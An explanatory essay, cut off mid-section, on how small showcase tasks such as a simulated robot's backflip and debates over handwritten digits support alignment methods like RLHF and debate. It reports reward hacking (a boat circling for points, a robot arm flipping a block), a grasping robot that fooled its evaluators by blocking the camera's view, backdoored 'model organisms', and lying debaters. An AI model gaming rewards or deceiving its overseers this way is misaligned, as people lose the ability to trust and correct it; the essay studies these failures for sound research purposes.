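# Small showcase tasks and confidence in AI alignment techniques

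## What is a showcase task, and which methods did such tasks introduce?

A showcase task is a small task that researchers use to introduce a method and persuade readers that it works. Several methods in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want, were introduced this way. In 2017 a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from a person's choices between pairs of video clips, and in 2018 two programs argued about which handwritten digit an image showed, before a judge that saw only a few of its pixels. The researchers used these small tasks to try out early, and show to others, methods meant for much harder work, some of it too hard for people to check.

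### Reinforcement learning and the reward function

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error in an environment such as a video game. After each step, the agent receives an observation of what happened and a number called the reward, and training adjusts the agent to increase its total reward over time. The reward function is the rule that turns events into rewards. Programmers traditionally write it by hand, which is easy enough in a game, where they can use the score, but most useful work has no score. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that for tasks from answering emails to running a business, the objective is available only indirectly, through the user's intentions.

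A hand-written reward can easily miss those intentions. For example, a restaurant owner who cannot cook might train an apprentice to make good food by paying a bonus for every plate that comes back empty. The apprentice could then learn to serve very small portions. The bonus is a reasonable guess at what she wants, but it ignores portion size.

The standard example from AI research is the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which gives points for hitting targets along the route but none for progress around the course. Researchers at the AI company OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that their agent instead found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the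 agent still scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

Reward hacking is scoring well on the measured reward without doing what the designer intended. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) collects around 60 examples of it and of closely related behaviour. In one, the designers wanted a robot arm to place a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead. A better rule would also require the red block to be the right way up and in line with the blue one, but a designer can easily forget one of these conditions. Better training makes the omission matter more, because a strong algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would have missed.

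### Preference learning and debate

Preference learning trains a system from human judgements of which of two behaviours is better. The restaurant owner may be unable to write a rule for good soup, but she can taste two soups and point to the better one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues presented a version of this method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). A person watches pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour and picks the better clip in each pair. A separate network, the reward model, learns to predict those choices. The agent then trains by reinforcement learning to maximise the reward model's output, while the person goes on comparing new clips. Researchers call this combination RLHF, for reinforcement learning from human feedback. Because the reward model stands in for the person most of the time, the person has to look at only a small share of what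 the agent does. The method was ultimately meant for goals that people can recognise but cannot write down and often cannot demonstrate. The paper's examples were cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, where nobody quite knows how to express success in terms of a robot's sensors. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), that the results can only be as good as the evaluator's sense of what correct behaviour looks like.

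Debate is a method for training AI systems on questions that people cannot judge unaided. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it in *AI safety via debate*. Two systems state their answers to a question and take turns making short statements, and a less informed or less capable judge picks the winner. Each system trains to win. For example, a restaurant owner cannot tell by tasting a home-cured ham whether it is safe to serve. If one cook says it is safe and another says it is unsafe, pointing to a three-day gap in the salting log, she can check the log even though she knows nothing about curing. OpenAI's post announcing the work, also titled *AI safety via debate* (2018), compared the systems to expert witnesses who try to convince a jury. The proposal depends on what the paper calls its central claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie in such a contest. The paper treats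 this as a question to be tested by experiment in each setting.

The two methods therefore suit tasks of different difficulty. In the scheme of Irving and colleagues, people can perform the easiest tasks themselves, so a system can learn these by copying people. Preference learning is for tasks that people cannot perform but can judge, such as the paper's example of a backflip. Debate is for tasks that people need help even to judge. Supervising a system on such tasks is called scalable oversight.

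Preference learning works only if evaluating a result is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues stated this as an assumption about many tasks, with yes-or-no questions as an exception. For example, judging whether "yes" is the right answer to "Is this ham safe?" takes as much knowledge as answering the question. They proposed asking for an explanation as well, since people can usually check an explanation more easily than they can produce one. Debate adds an opponent with a reason to attack the explanation.

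### Four things a small experiment can be

Suppose the owner now wants to know whether teaching by tasting works, so she tries it on one dish, an omelette. What she can conclude depends on how she sets up the trial.

She might teach one apprentice only by judging pairs of omelettes, and end up with a good omelette. That would be an existence proof, which shows that something can happen but not how often or under what conditions. A single success is enough to refute the claim that the thing is impossible. *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), a position paper on AI systems that carry out scientific research, makes the same distinction about its own results. Its five runs per prompt support the claim that a behaviour exists but do not test how common it is.

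Some existence proofs need no experiment. Leike and colleagues gave a short one for reward functions. If there is at least one possible course of events in which the agent behaves acceptably, then there is a reward function that rewards only such courses of events, and an agent that maximised it perfectly would behave acceptably. They immediately raised questions this leaves open, including whether a reward model could learn such a function from a reasonable amount of data.

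A controlled experiment instead tests whether the method caused the result. With a single apprentice, the owner cannot rule out that he would have learned omelettes anyway, so she needs a comparison. She could hire twenty apprentices, teach ten by tasting and ten from a cookbook, and keep the kitchen, ingredients and hours the same for everyone. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to AI training. It defines the effect of a change as the expected outcome with the change minus the expected outcome without it, for one particular way of training a model. It calls a study internally valid if the difference it measures reflects a causal effect.

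Small AI systems can also serve as test subjects with a known fault. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes "model organisms", simplified systems that researchers build to study one safety problem under controlled conditions, much as medical researchers use mice with induced diseases. For example, researchers have given models a hidden trigger that sets off harmful behaviour, then checked whether a safety method detects it. The owner could similarly slip one bad egg into the basket to see whether her tasting catches it.

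A benchmark score is a result on a fixed set of tasks given to every candidate. If the apprentice sits a cookery exam of ten standard dishes and gets 82 out of 100, the owner can compare him with other apprentices. How well the 82 reflects his cooking in her restaurant depends on the exam's construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines as whether a test measures the phenomenon it is intended to measure. Among other things, the tasks should represent all the important aspects of the ability, and the score should predict later performance. An exam that doesn't include a busy Saturday night may do badly on both. Estimating a model's score from a small part of a benchmark adds another problem. König and colleagues cite evidence that methods for doing this fail for the best-performing models, which are often the ones of most interest.

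The owner may also put the apprentice in the front window to make omelettes where passers-by can see him, as an illustration for outsiders. Collins and Pinch (2002) describe a famous engineering precedent in *Crash!*. Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board moved spent nuclear fuel by rail in strong flasks, which made the public uneasy. In 1984 the board drove a diesel train into one of the flasks at a hundred miles per hour in front of television cameras. Its chairman, Sir Walter Marshall, explained that people had been unwilling to take the experts' word and had wanted to see it done, which implies that the experts themselves were already convinced.

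AI companies have also staged illustrations. In May 2024, Anthropic briefly let the public talk to a version of its model Claude that was fixated on the Golden Gate Bridge. Its researchers had used feature steering, which means finding the internal pattern that corresponds to a concept and turning it up or down. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* called the model "a research demonstration only" and said the goal was to let people see what research into the inner workings of models can achieve. According to Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), results like this one led the company's researchers to hypothesise that steering held promise, and they then tested it on social biases.

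The same showcase task can illustrate a method for general readers and show researchers who thought the idea absurd that it works in at least one case. It is a mistake to read the result as a measure of how well the method works overall, or as evidence that it beats alternatives it was never compared with.

### What it means for a result to carry over

The owner ultimately wants a restaurant, and perhaps a wedding banquet for two hundred guests. A method carries over if it achieves the same property on the harder task as it did on the showcase task. If the omelette showed that tasting produces food the owner truly likes, then tasting carries over to the banquet only if she truly likes that food too. A banquet that was merely cheap or quick wouldn't show that the method had carried over.

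König and colleagues discuss the same issue as a question of external validity, and the evidence they review is mixed. In one case, researchers used small models to predict accurately the performance of a model that took a thousand times more computation to train. In other cases, the predictions failed when the mix of training data changed. Some behaviours appear only above a certain size, so researchers cannot study them in smaller models. König and colleagues conclude that small-scale experiments alone cannot establish whether a finding holds at larger scale, and that researchers must also run experiments at that scale.

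At least four things can differ between a small task and the target.

Showcase tasks differ from real tasks most obviously in difficulty. A real task involves many more decisions, requires the agent to know much more about what the user wants, and offers more ways to do serious harm. Leike and colleagues note that an agent has more opportunities to cause damage when cleaning a room than when choosing music for someone. They add that researchers can restart a simulation after a disaster, whereas on real tasks an agent must avoid some outcomes entirely.

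The judge may become less competent as the task gets harder. The owner can assess an omelette in one bite, but she cannot taste that a dish will make her guests ill the next day. Leike and colleagues list delayed effects among several obstacles, along with highly technical material such as machine code and objects as complex as a folded protein.

The system's ability also matters, because a system that knows less than its supervisor is easier to supervise than one that knows far more. Leike and colleagues expect abler agents to produce more surprising unintended behaviour, but also to be better at avoiding unsafe situations. Small experiments often cannot include a system much more capable than its judge, so they use a substitute. In the digit debate this was an information gap, since only the debaters saw the whole image. That gap is a rather mild version of the one between a judge and a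 system whose reasoning the judge could never follow.

The last difference is optimisation pressure, which is how hard training pushes to increase the measured reward. After twenty tastings the apprentice makes a better soup, but after several thousand he may have learned that extra salt and butter win every comparison of single spoonfuls, so he makes a soup that nobody can finish. The test had this flaw from the start, and more training exposed it even though the owner's palate and the dish stayed the same.

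These differences tend to occur together, because harder tasks require more capable systems and are harder for judges to assess. When a method fails on the harder task, it can therefore be difficult to tell which difference caused the failure.

Some researchers state how their showcase tasks differ from the real problem. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, introduced iterated amplification, in which a person combines a system's answers to easier subquestions into an answer to a harder question, and the system learns from the result. Their experiments used a hand-coded algorithm in place of the person, and they wrote that the results therefore gave no evidence about whether people can break up real tasks in this way. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained strong models on labels from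 weaker ones, as an analogy for people supervising systems more capable than themselves, and listed the ways the analogy falls short.

| Method | Showcase task | Year | Claim the task was meant to support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference learning (Christiano and colleagues) | A simulated robot learns to do backflips | 2017 | Human comparisons can train modern reinforcement learning systems at an affordable cost |
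| Debate (Irving and colleagues) | Two programs reveal pixels of a handwritten digit to a judge | 2018 | Honesty has an advantage when two systems compete to convince a weaker judge |
| Iterated amplification (Christiano and colleagues) | Five toy algorithmic problems, such as finding distances in a network | 2018 | A system can learn complex behaviour from solutions to easier subproblems, with no outside source of correct answers |
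| Weak-to-strong training (Burns and colleagues) | A small model's labels train a larger model on language tasks, chess puzzles and predicting human preferences | 2023 | Strong models can outperform their weak supervisors, and researchers can already study the problem by experiment |
| Feature steering (Anthropic) | A public chat model becomes fixated on the Golden Gate Bridge | 2024 | Researchers can find and alter concepts inside a language model |

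## What did the backflip demonstration show?

Hopper, the robot that learned the backflip, is a model in a widely used physics simulator. It has one leg with three joints and moves in a vertical plane, so it cannot go sideways. The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* (2017) compared it to "a bendy lamp post". Christiano and colleagues trained it to flip backwards, land upright and flip again. They also tested the method on fifteen benchmark tasks, which are less well known but provide nearly all of the paper's measurements.

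### How the training loop works

Besides the reward model, the method trains a second neural network, the policy, which turns what the robot senses into movements. Three processes update the two networks, all running at the same time:

1. The policy acts in the simulator, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to collect more predicted reward.
2. Software cuts pairs of short clips from this behaviour, and a person picks the better clip in each pair.
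3. A training step fits the reward model to all the choices so far.

The updated reward model then supplies the reward for the policy's next attempts, which produce new clips to compare.

Each clip lasts one to two seconds. The person can also call a pair a tie, which counts as half a vote for each clip, or click "can't tell", which discards the pair. At the start the robot only flails, and on the robotics tasks a quarter of all comparisons came from this stage. Someone who wants a backflip might at first prefer a clip where the robot topples backwards to one where it topples forwards. Once it topples backwards regularly, they can start to prefer clips where it also leaves the ground.

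To learn from these choices, the reward model gives each moment of a clip a reward and adds the rewards up. If clip A has the total R(A) and clip B the total R(B), the predicted probability that the person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

where e is about 2.718. Suppose the totals are 2 and 1. Then e² is 7.39 and e¹ is 2.72, so the probability is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 0.73. Only the difference between the totals matters, and totals of 102 and 101 would give the same answer. Chess ratings work in a similar way: the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. Training adjusts the reward model to raise the probabilities it gives to the choices the person actually made.

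People sometimes click the wrong clip even when the right answer is obvious, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that the person answers at random 10 percent of the time. The probability in the example becomes 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.71, and no prediction can exceed 0.95. Without this allowance, one wrong click on an obvious pair could badly distort the reward model.

The researchers trained an ensemble of three reward models. Each learned from its own random resample of the comparisons, in which some appeared twice and others not at all. The policy's reward was the average of the three models' rescaled outputs.

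The software also used the ensemble to choose which clips to show. It drew ten times as many candidate pairs as the person would see and kept those on which the three models' predictions varied most. For example, if the models predict a 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 chance that the person will prefer clip A, the person's answer will be more informative than if all three had predicted 0.8. Christiano and colleagues called this a crude approximation to picking the most informative question, and found that on some tasks it worked worse than picking pairs at random.

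### The backflip run

The backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. OpenAI reported that the policy meanwhile gathered about 70 hours of experience in a simulator running much faster than real time. Each comparison showed two clips of a second and a half, so the person saw 45 minutes of footage, or roughly one percent of what the robot did.

Hopper's usual score rewards moving forwards, so it can't grade a backflip. The researchers judged the backflip by watching it, and published the video so others could too. They reported that the robot flipped consistently, but gave no success rate. They taught two other new behaviours the same way. A two-legged robot called Half-Cheetah learned to move forwards on one leg from 800 comparisons. In the driving game Enduro, an agent learned to stay level with other cars from about 1,300 comparisons, though changes in the background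 confused it.

The researchers gave the feedback for all three behaviours themselves, even though one aim of the method was to let non-experts teach an AI system. The introduction to the Christiano and colleagues conference paper lists the backflip among behaviours learned from "a non-expert human", but a later section states that the researchers supplied the feedback. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), the announcement from the AI company DeepMind, also gave the backflip as an example of what a non-expert could teach. The evidence that non-experts can teach the system comes from the benchmark tasks, where contractors who didn't know the algorithm did most of the comparing.

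### Results on tasks that had a score

For the benchmark tests, the researchers took tasks with an existing score, hid the score from the agent and used it only to grade the result. They also removed indirect clues. A robotics episode normally ends when the robot falls over, and the agent could learn something about what it should do from that, so they stopped episodes from ending that way. In the games, they blacked out the score on the screen.

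The paper then compared three ways of training an agent. One agent learned from people's comparisons of clips, and another from a program that always chose the clip with the higher true score. A third received the true score as its reward, as in ordinary reinforcement learning.

On eight simulated robotics tasks, training with 700 human comparisons came close to matching ordinary reinforcement learning, although it was less stable. A human answer was usually at least half as useful as the program's, and at most equally useful. On a four-legged robot called Ant, human answers worked better than the program's, apparently because the researchers had asked people to favour clips in which the robot stood upright.

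Agents trained with 1,400 of the program's answers scored slightly higher than those trained on the true score. Christiano and colleagues suggested that the learned reward gave more helpful guidance along the way. One of their three peer reviewers found the result highly unexpected and the explanation unsatisfying. None of the reviews mentions the backflip.

The seven Atari games were harder, and the results with 5,500 human comparisons were uneven. In Enduro, the method beat the standard algorithm, which rarely overtook a car by chance and so had little to learn from, whereas people rewarded any progress towards overtaking. In Qbert, where the player hops around a pyramid changing the colour of its blocks, the agent trained by people never got past the first level. The researchers thought that short clips of the game might be too confusing to judge. Leike and colleagues wrote in the DeepMind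 post that the method "failed to work at all" in a couple of games such as Qbert and Breakout. According to the paper, however, agents taught by the program improved substantially at Breakout, though they never matched ordinary reinforcement learning.

Every result with human feedback came from a single run, while the other curves averaged five runs on the robotics tasks and three on the games. Reinforcement learning results can vary widely between runs, so a small gap between the human and program results means little. The evidence that the algorithm works with good answers is stronger than the evidence about how well it works with people's answers. An independent reproduction on GitHub adds some support. It trained an agent to play Pong using a program's preferences and to stay alongside other cars in Enduro using a person's.

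Christiano and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time to see what each contributed. In one test, they collected comparisons only at the beginning of training. The Pong agent then sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to extremely long rallies. A program made the comparisons, so human error cannot explain the failure.

Leike and colleagues explained this failure as reward hacking. When feedback stops early, the agent keeps exploring, and the reward model has to estimate rewards for situations that nobody has compared. If some of those estimates are too high, training steers the policy towards those situations. The loop keeps collecting comparisons so that the person can correct such errors as they appear.

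### Could the researchers have written the reward by hand?

The backflip was appealing partly because it seemed to need human feedback. In the preprint, Christiano and colleagues wrote that it was "unclear how to hand-engineer a reward function" for behaviours of this kind. The conference version uses the milder phrase "hard-to-specify". In a footnote to its blog post, OpenAI reported that the researchers had spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand. The reward worked, but the backflip it produced was "a lot less elegant" than the one learned from feedback.

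OpenAI printed the code, which comes to a single formula:

reward = backward rotation × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × joint effort + 0.05 × backward speed)

The formula mostly rewards spinning backwards quickly, with small bonuses for spinning while high up, pushing with the joints, or travelling backwards. It has no term for a clean landing or good form. The robot presumably lands on its foot only because it cannot keep spinning after a fall, which may be why the motion looks worse.

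The footnote undercuts the preprint's wording, since two hours of work produced a usable reward. The advantage of feedback was more modest. It took less than half the time and gave a better-looking flip, in a single comparison that the researchers judged themselves. It also required less knowledge. Someone writing the formula has to know which of the simulator's numbers represent rotation and height, while anyone who can recognise a backflip can compare clips.

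Later work supports the view that hand-written rewards miss things people can see. *PEBBLE* (2021), which introduced a form of preference learning that needs less human feedback, describes a simulated walker that earned the maximum score on a standard hand-written reward while using only one leg. With 200 human comparisons, it learned to walk on both. *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025) studied drone stunts. A person compared about a thousand pairs of flights, and the researchers checked those choices against a reward that experts had shaped by hand. Excluding ties, the two agreed only 60.7 percent of the time, where chance would give 50 percent. A drone trained on the person's preferences performed its looping manoeuvre in simulation and on real hardware.

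Writing a reward for the backflip soon became easy, however. In *Text2Reward*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023) asked the language model GPT-4 to write reward code from a description of the goal and the simulator. The researchers judged from video that Hopper, trained on that code, did a backflip in all 100 test runs, without anyone having compared clips. OpenAI had put its reward formula for the backflip online six years earlier, so GPT-4 may have learned from it. But the same approach produced a front flip in 99 of 100 runs.

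### How later researchers reused the backflip

The backflip was easy to repeat. The robot came with a standard set of environments, and OpenAI had published a reward that could serve as a score. OpenAI later released its feedback software, described in *Gathering human feedback*, which took under 1,000 lines of code. Several groups went on to test their own methods on the backflip.

In *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback*, Gandhi, Oates and colleagues (2019) had people rate how closely a robot's movements resembled a video of a backflip. With 350 ratings, their robot did two backflips in eight seconds. The 2017 method did one with 350 comparisons, and a robot trained directly on OpenAI's formula did two. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the 2017 method, which originally used 900 comparisons. The demonstration video also came from the robot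 trained on the formula, so the new method had a finished backflip to copy.

The reported scores also show how poorly the formula measures backflips. The robot trained on the formula scored 19,860 and the one trained from the video scored 3,365, yet both flipped twice. A researcher who looked only at the scores would have thought the first robot was about six times better.

Other researchers replaced the person with the formula. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (2023), a program uses the hand-written reward to answer every comparison without error. This makes experiments cheap and repeatable, but it tests whether an algorithm can recover a rule that somebody has already written, whereas the original demonstration was meant to do without one.

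The number of comparisons needed fell quickly. The *PEBBLE* robot learned a backflip from 50 comparisons, again with the researchers as teachers. Before asking for any feedback, the method lets the robot practise many different movements, so that the first clips contain something worth comparing. It also reuses old experience by recalculating the rewards whenever the reward model changes.

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, made the task harder by asking for two rotations in each jump. This exposed a weakness in the 2017 formula that the single backflip could not have revealed. The formula adds up rewards that depend only on what the robot senses and does at each moment, and at any given moment a second rotation can look just like a first one. Kim and colleagues used a reward model that takes the preceding moments into account and gives some moments more weight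 than others. Their robot learned the double backflip from 300 comparisons, while an agent with the older kind of reward model failed to learn it.

| Work | Human input | Result on Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | 900 comparisons | Repeated single backflips |
| OpenAI's hand-written reward, 2017 | Two hours of writing | Backflips, less elegant |
| Gandhi and colleagues, 2019 | 350 similarity ratings and one video | Two backflips in eight seconds |
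| *PEBBLE*, 2021 | 50 comparisons | Single backflip |
| Kim and colleagues, 2023 | 300 comparisons | Double backflip |
| Xie and colleagues, 2023 | A written instruction to GPT-4 | Backflip in 100 of 100 runs |

### What the demonstration established and what it could not test

The backflip is an existence proof that a deep reinforcement learning system can learn a behaviour for which nobody had written a reward function, using feedback that one person can give in an hour. That was a real advance in 2017. The closest earlier work dealt with robots that had only four degrees of freedom, and it relied on hand-coded features. Using a person directly as the reward function would have meant watching hundreds or thousands of hours of behaviour.

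The benchmark tasks support the point about cost. For an Atari game, Christiano and colleagues estimated about $25 for computing and about $36 for 5,000 comparisons at the US minimum wage. Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, object that people must make hundreds of comparisons to teach a robot even to walk forwards, and cannot choose which clips to compare. Their interface lets people compare whole groups of clips, and in their tests experts recorded 86.7 percent more preferences with it.

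Dario Amodei, a co-author of the 2017 paper, told The Register at the time that the results were limited to very simple environments. The simplicity of Hopper's environment matters for oversight because the person judging the backflip can see everything relevant. The robot moves in a plane, the camera views it from the side, and a backflip takes only a second or two, so it is hard to imagine a bad backflip that looks like a good one.

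OpenAI's blog post describes a task in which appearances did mislead the people judging a simulated robot from video. The robot was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to place its gripper between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. More comparisons of the same kind would not have helped, because the reward model correctly predicted the evaluators' approval and the evaluators were wrong. In the Pong failure, the reward model itself was wrong because it had too little feedback. The researchers fixed the grasping problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

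The fix worked because the researchers could tell that the robot wasn't holding anything and knew why people had been fooled. On a task where even the researchers could not tell whether the robot had succeeded, they would not know that they needed a fix. The backflip could not test what happens on such a task, and in one respect the robotics benchmarks couldn't either. Their original scores penalized using too much force at the joints, but Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty because a person cannot see force in a video.

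The video also doesn't show whether the reward model had learned what a backflip is. The policy and the reward model developed together, and the person corrected the reward model on whatever the policy was doing at the time. The reward model only had to be right about those movements to produce a good backflip. One of the peer reviewers asked how closely the learned reward matched the true one, and called this important for extending the method to other domains.

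In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023), McKinney, Krueger and colleagues tested this directly on Half-Cheetah, using preferences generated by a program. They trained an agent and a reward model together, froze the reward model, and used it to train new agents from scratch. When they gave the original agent more practice between rounds of comparisons, its true score rose, but the new agents' scores fell. They suspect that the extra practice left too few clips of bad or middling behaviour, so the reward model gave new agents little guidance. They note that their environments were simple and that the cause may differ on larger tasks.

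The 2017 video shows only the robot that learned alongside the reward model, so it isn't evidence that the reward model can be reused, for instance to train a different robot or to train with a stronger algorithm. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants a backflip, since they can keep the trained robot and discard the reward model.

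## What did the debates over digits and pets show?

The person judging the backflip could see everything that mattered, but Irving and colleagues tried debate on two games that hide nearly all the evidence from the judge. In the first, the only one that produced measurements, computer players argue about a handwritten digit. In the second, people argue about whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog.

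### How one debate can stand for many

Irving and colleagues explain debate with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no further objection, Bob wins.

The judge has heard only one line of argument, which left out the beaches in Bali and the pleasant summers in Alaska. But Alice wanted to win, so if she had known a stronger objection to Bali than the passport, she would have raised it. A single debate between strong players is therefore evidence about the many other debates they could have had. Similarly, in the board game Go, an amateur can't tell which of a professional's moves were good, but can count the score at the end and see who won.

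In the full proposal, each player chooses its answer freely, and both may choose the same one. Irving and colleagues hoped that, if lying is harder than refuting a lie, both players would do best by telling the truth as convincingly as possible, and that training would teach them to do so. After training, the system can answer questions without a debate.

### What a weak judge could check in theory

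Irving and colleagues supported the idea with a theorem from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. They replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or the cube. On its own, such a judge can answer only questions that are easy to compute. If one system supplies a proof, the judge can also settle questions whose answers are easy to check, as with a completed sudoku. With two opposed players and enough turns, it can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

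Their example is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). The debate could run as follows:

1. Alice has to say how many primes are in each half of the range. The true counts are four and two, so she must be wrong about at least one half. She says four and three, and Bob points to the upper half, 9 to 16.
2. She splits her three into one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16. Bob points to 13 to 16.
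3. She splits her two into one from 13 to 14 and one from 15 to 16. Bob points to 15 to 16.
4. She now has to name a prime and picks 15. The judge finds that 15 is 3 × 5, so Bob wins.

The judge did a few additions and tested one number. Each round halves the range, so a debate about the primes up to 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) takes only about 100 rounds. If Alice had told the truth, Bob would have had no false count to point to.

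The theorem assumes perfect play, unlimited computing power for the players and a judge that never makes mistakes. Irving and colleagues called it an analogy and did not expect real systems to solve all of PSPACE. To play honestly, Alice has to know the true count, which can take vastly more work than the judge could do. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed debates in which the honest side needs only polynomially many steps, even if the dishonest side can use exponentially many.

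The paper also explains why debate needs two players. Complexity theorists already knew that a single untrusted system can prove any PSPACE claim to a polynomial-time judge by answering the judge's questions, as long as the problem has an exact mathematical definition. That guarantee fails when the answer depends on human judgements that nobody can express as a formula. Under suitable assumptions, the judge can still check such answers with only a few human judgements if two systems compete.

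A newer paper, *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), proved that the judge needs to read very little of the transcript for any question an efficient debate can settle. The number of bits the judge must read grows with the logarithm of the question's length, so doubling the length adds only a fixed number.

None of this shows that a system would learn to debate honestly. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) points out that a winning strategy can exist without training ever finding it. The paper also shows that a judge's mistakes can multiply. For any number d greater than 1, it constructs learning problems in which k misjudged debates lead to roughly d times k wrong answers or more.

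### How the digit experiment worked

The digits came from MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten numerals, white on black. Irving and colleagues first trained a neural network to act as the judge, naming the digit from six randomly chosen nonzero pixels, which are pixels that contain some of the white stroke. They trained a second judge on four pixels. They kept both judges fixed during the games, because training them alongside the players would have required the correct answers, and debate is meant to work without those.

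One player argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing nonzero pixels. Neither could fake a pixel, but the liar could choose misleading ones. In an example from the announcement by Irving and colleagues, Alice wants the judge to mistake a 5 for a 6, so she reveals pixels along the curve at the bottom. Bob responds with pixels in the top right corner, where most 6s have none.

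The researchers ran the game with and without precommitment. With precommitment, the liar names a false digit before the game, and the judge only decides which of the two named digits fits better. Without it, the judge chooses among all ten digits and the liar wins if the choice is wrong, so the liar can switch to a different false digit during the game.

In this experiment, a search program of the kind used for Go picked the moves for both sides, so no system learned to debate. Before each move, the program tried 10,000 continuations and used the judge itself to score them. The players could therefore foresee how the judge would react, which people debating in front of another person cannot do. The results approximate perfect play against one particular judge, so we can't tell from them whether training would produce honest debaters.

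For each image in the precommitment version, the program played against all nine possible lies, and the liar won the image if any of them succeeded. The researchers averaged three runs for each lie so that the liar would not win just because of one bad search. Without this averaging, the honest player would have won 87.7 percent of the time with six pixels and 83.8 percent with four.

| Pixels | First to move | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest wins without precommitment | Honest wins with precommitment |
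|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Honest player | 48.2% | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | Liar | 48.2% | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 4 | Average | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | Honest player | 59.4% | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | Liar | 59.4% | 81.5% | 90.4% |
| 6 | Average | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Irving and colleagues assigned the roles to find out which strategy a player should choose if it were free to be honest or lie. If honesty beats every lie, a player trained to win should learn to be honest. With six pixels and precommitment, honesty beat every lie on 88.9 percent of the images. On the other 11.1 percent, at least one lie beat the truth, so a player trained only to win would have had a reason to lie.

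### What the rise from 59.4 to 88.9 percent measures

According to the paper's abstract, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent. The two tests behind those figures differed in who chose the pixels and what the judge had to decide.

The 59.4 percent comes from a choice among ten digits, where guessing would score 10 percent. The 88.9 percent comes from choices between two digits, but the honest player had to win against all nine wrong digits. If the judge flipped a coin in each of those nine games, the honest player would win on only one image in 512.

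Precommitment helps the honest player, who then knows which lie to refute. The player can reveal the top right corner to rule out a 6, and a different part of the image to rule out a 3. If the same six pixels had to rule out all nine wrong digits, the judge would again have to choose among all ten.

The game without precommitment is a fairer comparison with random pixels, because the judge chooses among ten digits in both cases. With six pixels, the judge's accuracy rose from 59.4 to 74.4 percent when the two players chose the pixels. Precommitment added another 14.5 points, about half of the total gain. With four pixels, the players' choices added 11.5 points and precommitment added 25.5. Precommitment is a legitimate part of the method, since debaters are supposed to state their answers first, but the headline figure combines its effect with that of choosing pixels well.

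The table also has no condition in which an honest helper alone picks the pixels. With the same search program, such a helper would presumably lead the judge to the right answer on almost every image, and comparing that result with the debate's would show how much the liar lowered the judge's accuracy. A drop wouldn't count against debate, because in practice nobody knows which helper is honest. A fairer comparison is with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, right or wrong. A liar choosing all six pixels could presumably fool the judge on most images, so debate would probably have beaten consultancy comfortably, but the experiment did not test this.

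Hudson, Sosis and Petrov (2026), in *Decision-Relevant Predictions*, returned to the digits to ask whether a reward can get a helper to show the judge everything relevant and nothing else. They proved that this is impossible in general with one helper. Sometimes the judge needs no further information, so showing nothing must then earn the top reward. But the helper can then show nothing every time, and the judge won't know what it has missed. Their solution is to add a second helper, who is rewarded for revealing something that changes the judge's decision.

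Unlike the 2018 experiment, this one trained a model to choose the pixels. The model revealed about 35 on average, and the judge named 98.6 percent of the digits correctly. The judge was also harder to fool, because Hudson and colleagues had trained it against deliberately misleading pixels. Even so, more true pixels from the same image could often sway its decisions. In one set of tests, only 41 percent of its decisions both matched the decision on the full image and held up when the researchers searched for up to 32 extra pixels that would shift them. Stricter training raised this to 91 percent, but the model then revealed about 72 pixels.

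### Why 8 and 9 made the best lies

The successful lies in the debates clustered on 8 and 9, whereas the judge's errors on random pixels were spread fairly widely over the digits. A 5 was especially easy to pass off as an 8, and a 4 as a 9.

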